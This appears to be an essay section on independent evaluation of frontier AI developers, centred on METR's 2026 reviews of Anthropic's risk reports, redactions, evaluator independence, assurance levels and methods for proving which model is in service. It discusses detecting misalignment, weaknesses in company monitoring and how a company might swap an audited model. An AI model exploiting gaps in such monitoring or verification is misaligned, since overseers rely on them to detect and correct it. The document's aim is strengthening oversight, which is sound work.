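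Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call "relatively lightweight". They based the review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, without examining the models or the company's records. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or stop its publication but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after receiving its comments.

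Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk. They agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because they trusted the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

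An assessor can consistently accept a risk report's conclusion and reject the argument for it. If a model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the risk is low even if the company has failed to detect misalignment. But this argument has to be made again for each more capable model. The review appeared more than three months after the date the risk report covers, which is a long time when the conclusion depends on what models can't yet do.

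The reviewers were also not confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk. This limits how much a verdict of "low" should reassure anyone. In an invented example, a reader starts out 80% sure that the risk is low. The company's methods produce a verdict of "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low, and 70% of the time when it is high. After reading the verdict, the reader should be only slightly more confident:

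0.80 × 0.95 / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70) = 0.84

If the methods missed a high risk only 10% of the time, the same verdict would raise the reader's confidence to 97%.

In May, an earlier review by METR (2026) had reached a similar split verdict on Anthropic's February claim that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR criticised the survey's framing, coarse answers and small sample, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone.

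The size of such a survey matters a great deal. If a company asks 16 people whether a model could do a colleague's job and all of them say no, the share of staff who would say yes could still be as high as 17%. If one of the 16 answers was actually missing, and that person would have said yes, the upper limit rises to 26%. (These numbers are invented.)

### More access and more redactions

On 15 October, a few days before the misalignment review appeared, Anthropic announced a much closer arrangement. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes "employee-like access" for a METR team, which will publish its risk assessments. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators have company equipment and desks, but Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

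One reason for such access is that a test of the finished model comes too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a company may use a model internally long before releasing it. Some risks also depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. Apollo Research has an interest in the idea because it has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but Anthropic's most capable model in July illustrates the point about internal use well.

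On 5 November, METR published two assessments based on greater access. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

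The redactions matter more because METR thought much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in several ways. Readers who can't see it have to accept METR's interpretation or reject it without good grounds. But METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where their information is incomplete.

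The October review was the opposite, with little access and no redactions. Deeper access lets an assessor reach a better-informed conclusion, but the public may be able to check less of it. But heavy redaction is not inevitable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that none of the redacted information was important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

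The second November assessment was METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). After reading a private version of the report, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, though it also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. If that figure were uncertain by even 5%, the true value could be between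 about 1.87 and 2.07. The public statement may have been accurate, but readers could not tell how close the estimate was to 2.

### Reasons for secrecy

Anthropic argues that some information about its models could help malicious people, and that some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It described the November redactions as an attempt to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That might be a safety reason as well as a commercial one, if faster progress elsewhere is dangerous. Outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more for a particular redaction, and Anthropic benefits from both.

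Sharing secrets with an assessor also creates a security risk. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. But an assessor that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target, so a company can reasonably ask how well the assessor protects them.

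Still, the company need not have the final word on what to remove. In March, reviewers for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) read an unredacted report and assessed the redactions in the public version. This check could become a regular audit item. For each important redaction, the assessor would record the reason, whether a summary could have replaced the details, and whether the removed passage made the company look better or worse. A company that mostly removed unfavourable evidence would then have to explain the pattern. The withheld examples about monitoring suggest that such removals would be worth counting.

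Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks the current discussion puts too much emphasis on verification. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' safety claims are too general for anyone to confirm or disprove cleanly. Cotra would rather have outsiders investigate the main questions about risk and publish as much of the evidence as possible. Other scientists could then form their own views and notice when an assessor was incompetent or too friendly, and companies could learn from one another's methods.

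This is a good answer to vague claims, but it doesn't resolve the conflict over secrets. Cotra accepts that some redaction is necessary, and even complete openness from METR would not have revealed the evidence Anthropic redacted in November.

### Who pays, and who can end the arrangement

An assessor that depends on a company's fees, like the bias auditors that New York City employers hire, has a reason not to upset that company. Donations can weaken this incentive. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Anthropic says that its evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

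Social ties, as well as money, can bias an assessor. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would disqualify people with such ties. Gyges also considers METR too small for the task and objects that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given METR.

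The published reviews are some evidence against bias. An assessor biased toward its host would have been unlikely to call the host's report far from adequate, or to suggest that the company's models had crossed a warning threshold. But the reviews don't resolve the concern about authority. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Unlike a bank, which can't remove its supervisors, Anthropic could end METR's access. A contract could reduce this problem by fixing the length of access in advance and requiring the company to publish its reasons for ending it early.

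### Levels of assurance

When two reviews both use the word "low", readers can easily miss that one assessor read a single document while the other spent weeks with internal data. The proposal *Frontier AI Auditing* would make this difference visible by defining four levels of assurance. These range from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checking that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

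The levels measure how closely an auditor looked, not how safe the system is. A dangerous model could receive a much more thorough audit than a harmless one. A company could also advertise a low level to customers who don't know what it means. Any published level should therefore appear beside the findings, the auditor's access and any open questions.

The higher levels will be hard to reach. Continuous checking requires assessors who can stay for months, and resistance to deception requires some evidence from outside the company. At a minimum, assessors have to know which model the company is running.

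### Proving which model is in service

A company could let an auditor test one model and then serve customers a cheaper or less restricted one. More often, it will update the model after the audit. The auditor can record the hash of the model it tested, but if the hash of the model in use comes from the company, the auditor still has to trust the company.

Special hardware can reduce how much an auditor has to trust the company. When a server starts, a secure chip computes a hash of the software and model that the server loads, then signs the hash with a key that the company cannot read. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with the one from the audit. This works only if the chip's maker is trustworthy and the chip has no security flaw. A large model runs on many chips, so the check has to cover all of them.

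A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of a trusted chip. The company produces a proof that a particular answer came from the audited model, and anyone can check the proof without learning the model's parameters. Producing the proof takes far more computing than producing the answer, so a company would probably prove only a sample of its answers.

An auditor can use a fairly small sample to check whether the audited model wrote nearly all of the company's answers. By the rule of three, if the audited model wrote all of 60 randomly chosen answers, the auditor can be 95% confident that another model wrote fewer than 5% of the total. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 answers. The company must commit to its answers before it learns which ones the auditor will choose.

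Both methods show only that the model is the same, not that it is safe. They may also miss changes to the rest of the system. OpenAI's emergency change to ChatGPT's system prompt, for example, would have left the model's hash the same. The proof must therefore also cover the system prompt, the filters and, for an agent, the tools it can use.

### Better tools for assessors

Assessors have plenty of tools, but Kim and colleagues cite a review which found that about two-thirds of responsible-AI tools came with no evidence that they were usable or effective. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reports. Repeating a test requires the original prompts and software. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face in the summer of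 2026, it published a description of its methods but not its prompts or code, according to Cotra.

Embedded assessors use the company's own equipment and search its records, which raises Power's worry about audit tools that become part of the client's system. If the company's search tool misses an incident, the assessor may conclude that it never happened.

An assessor can test for this by interviewing staff about past incidents and checking whether the company's search tool finds them. If staff list 50 incidents and the tool finds only 35, it has missed 30% of them. It probably misses a larger share of the incidents that staff didn't list, because people are most likely to remember incidents that drew attention, and those are also the most likely to be on record.
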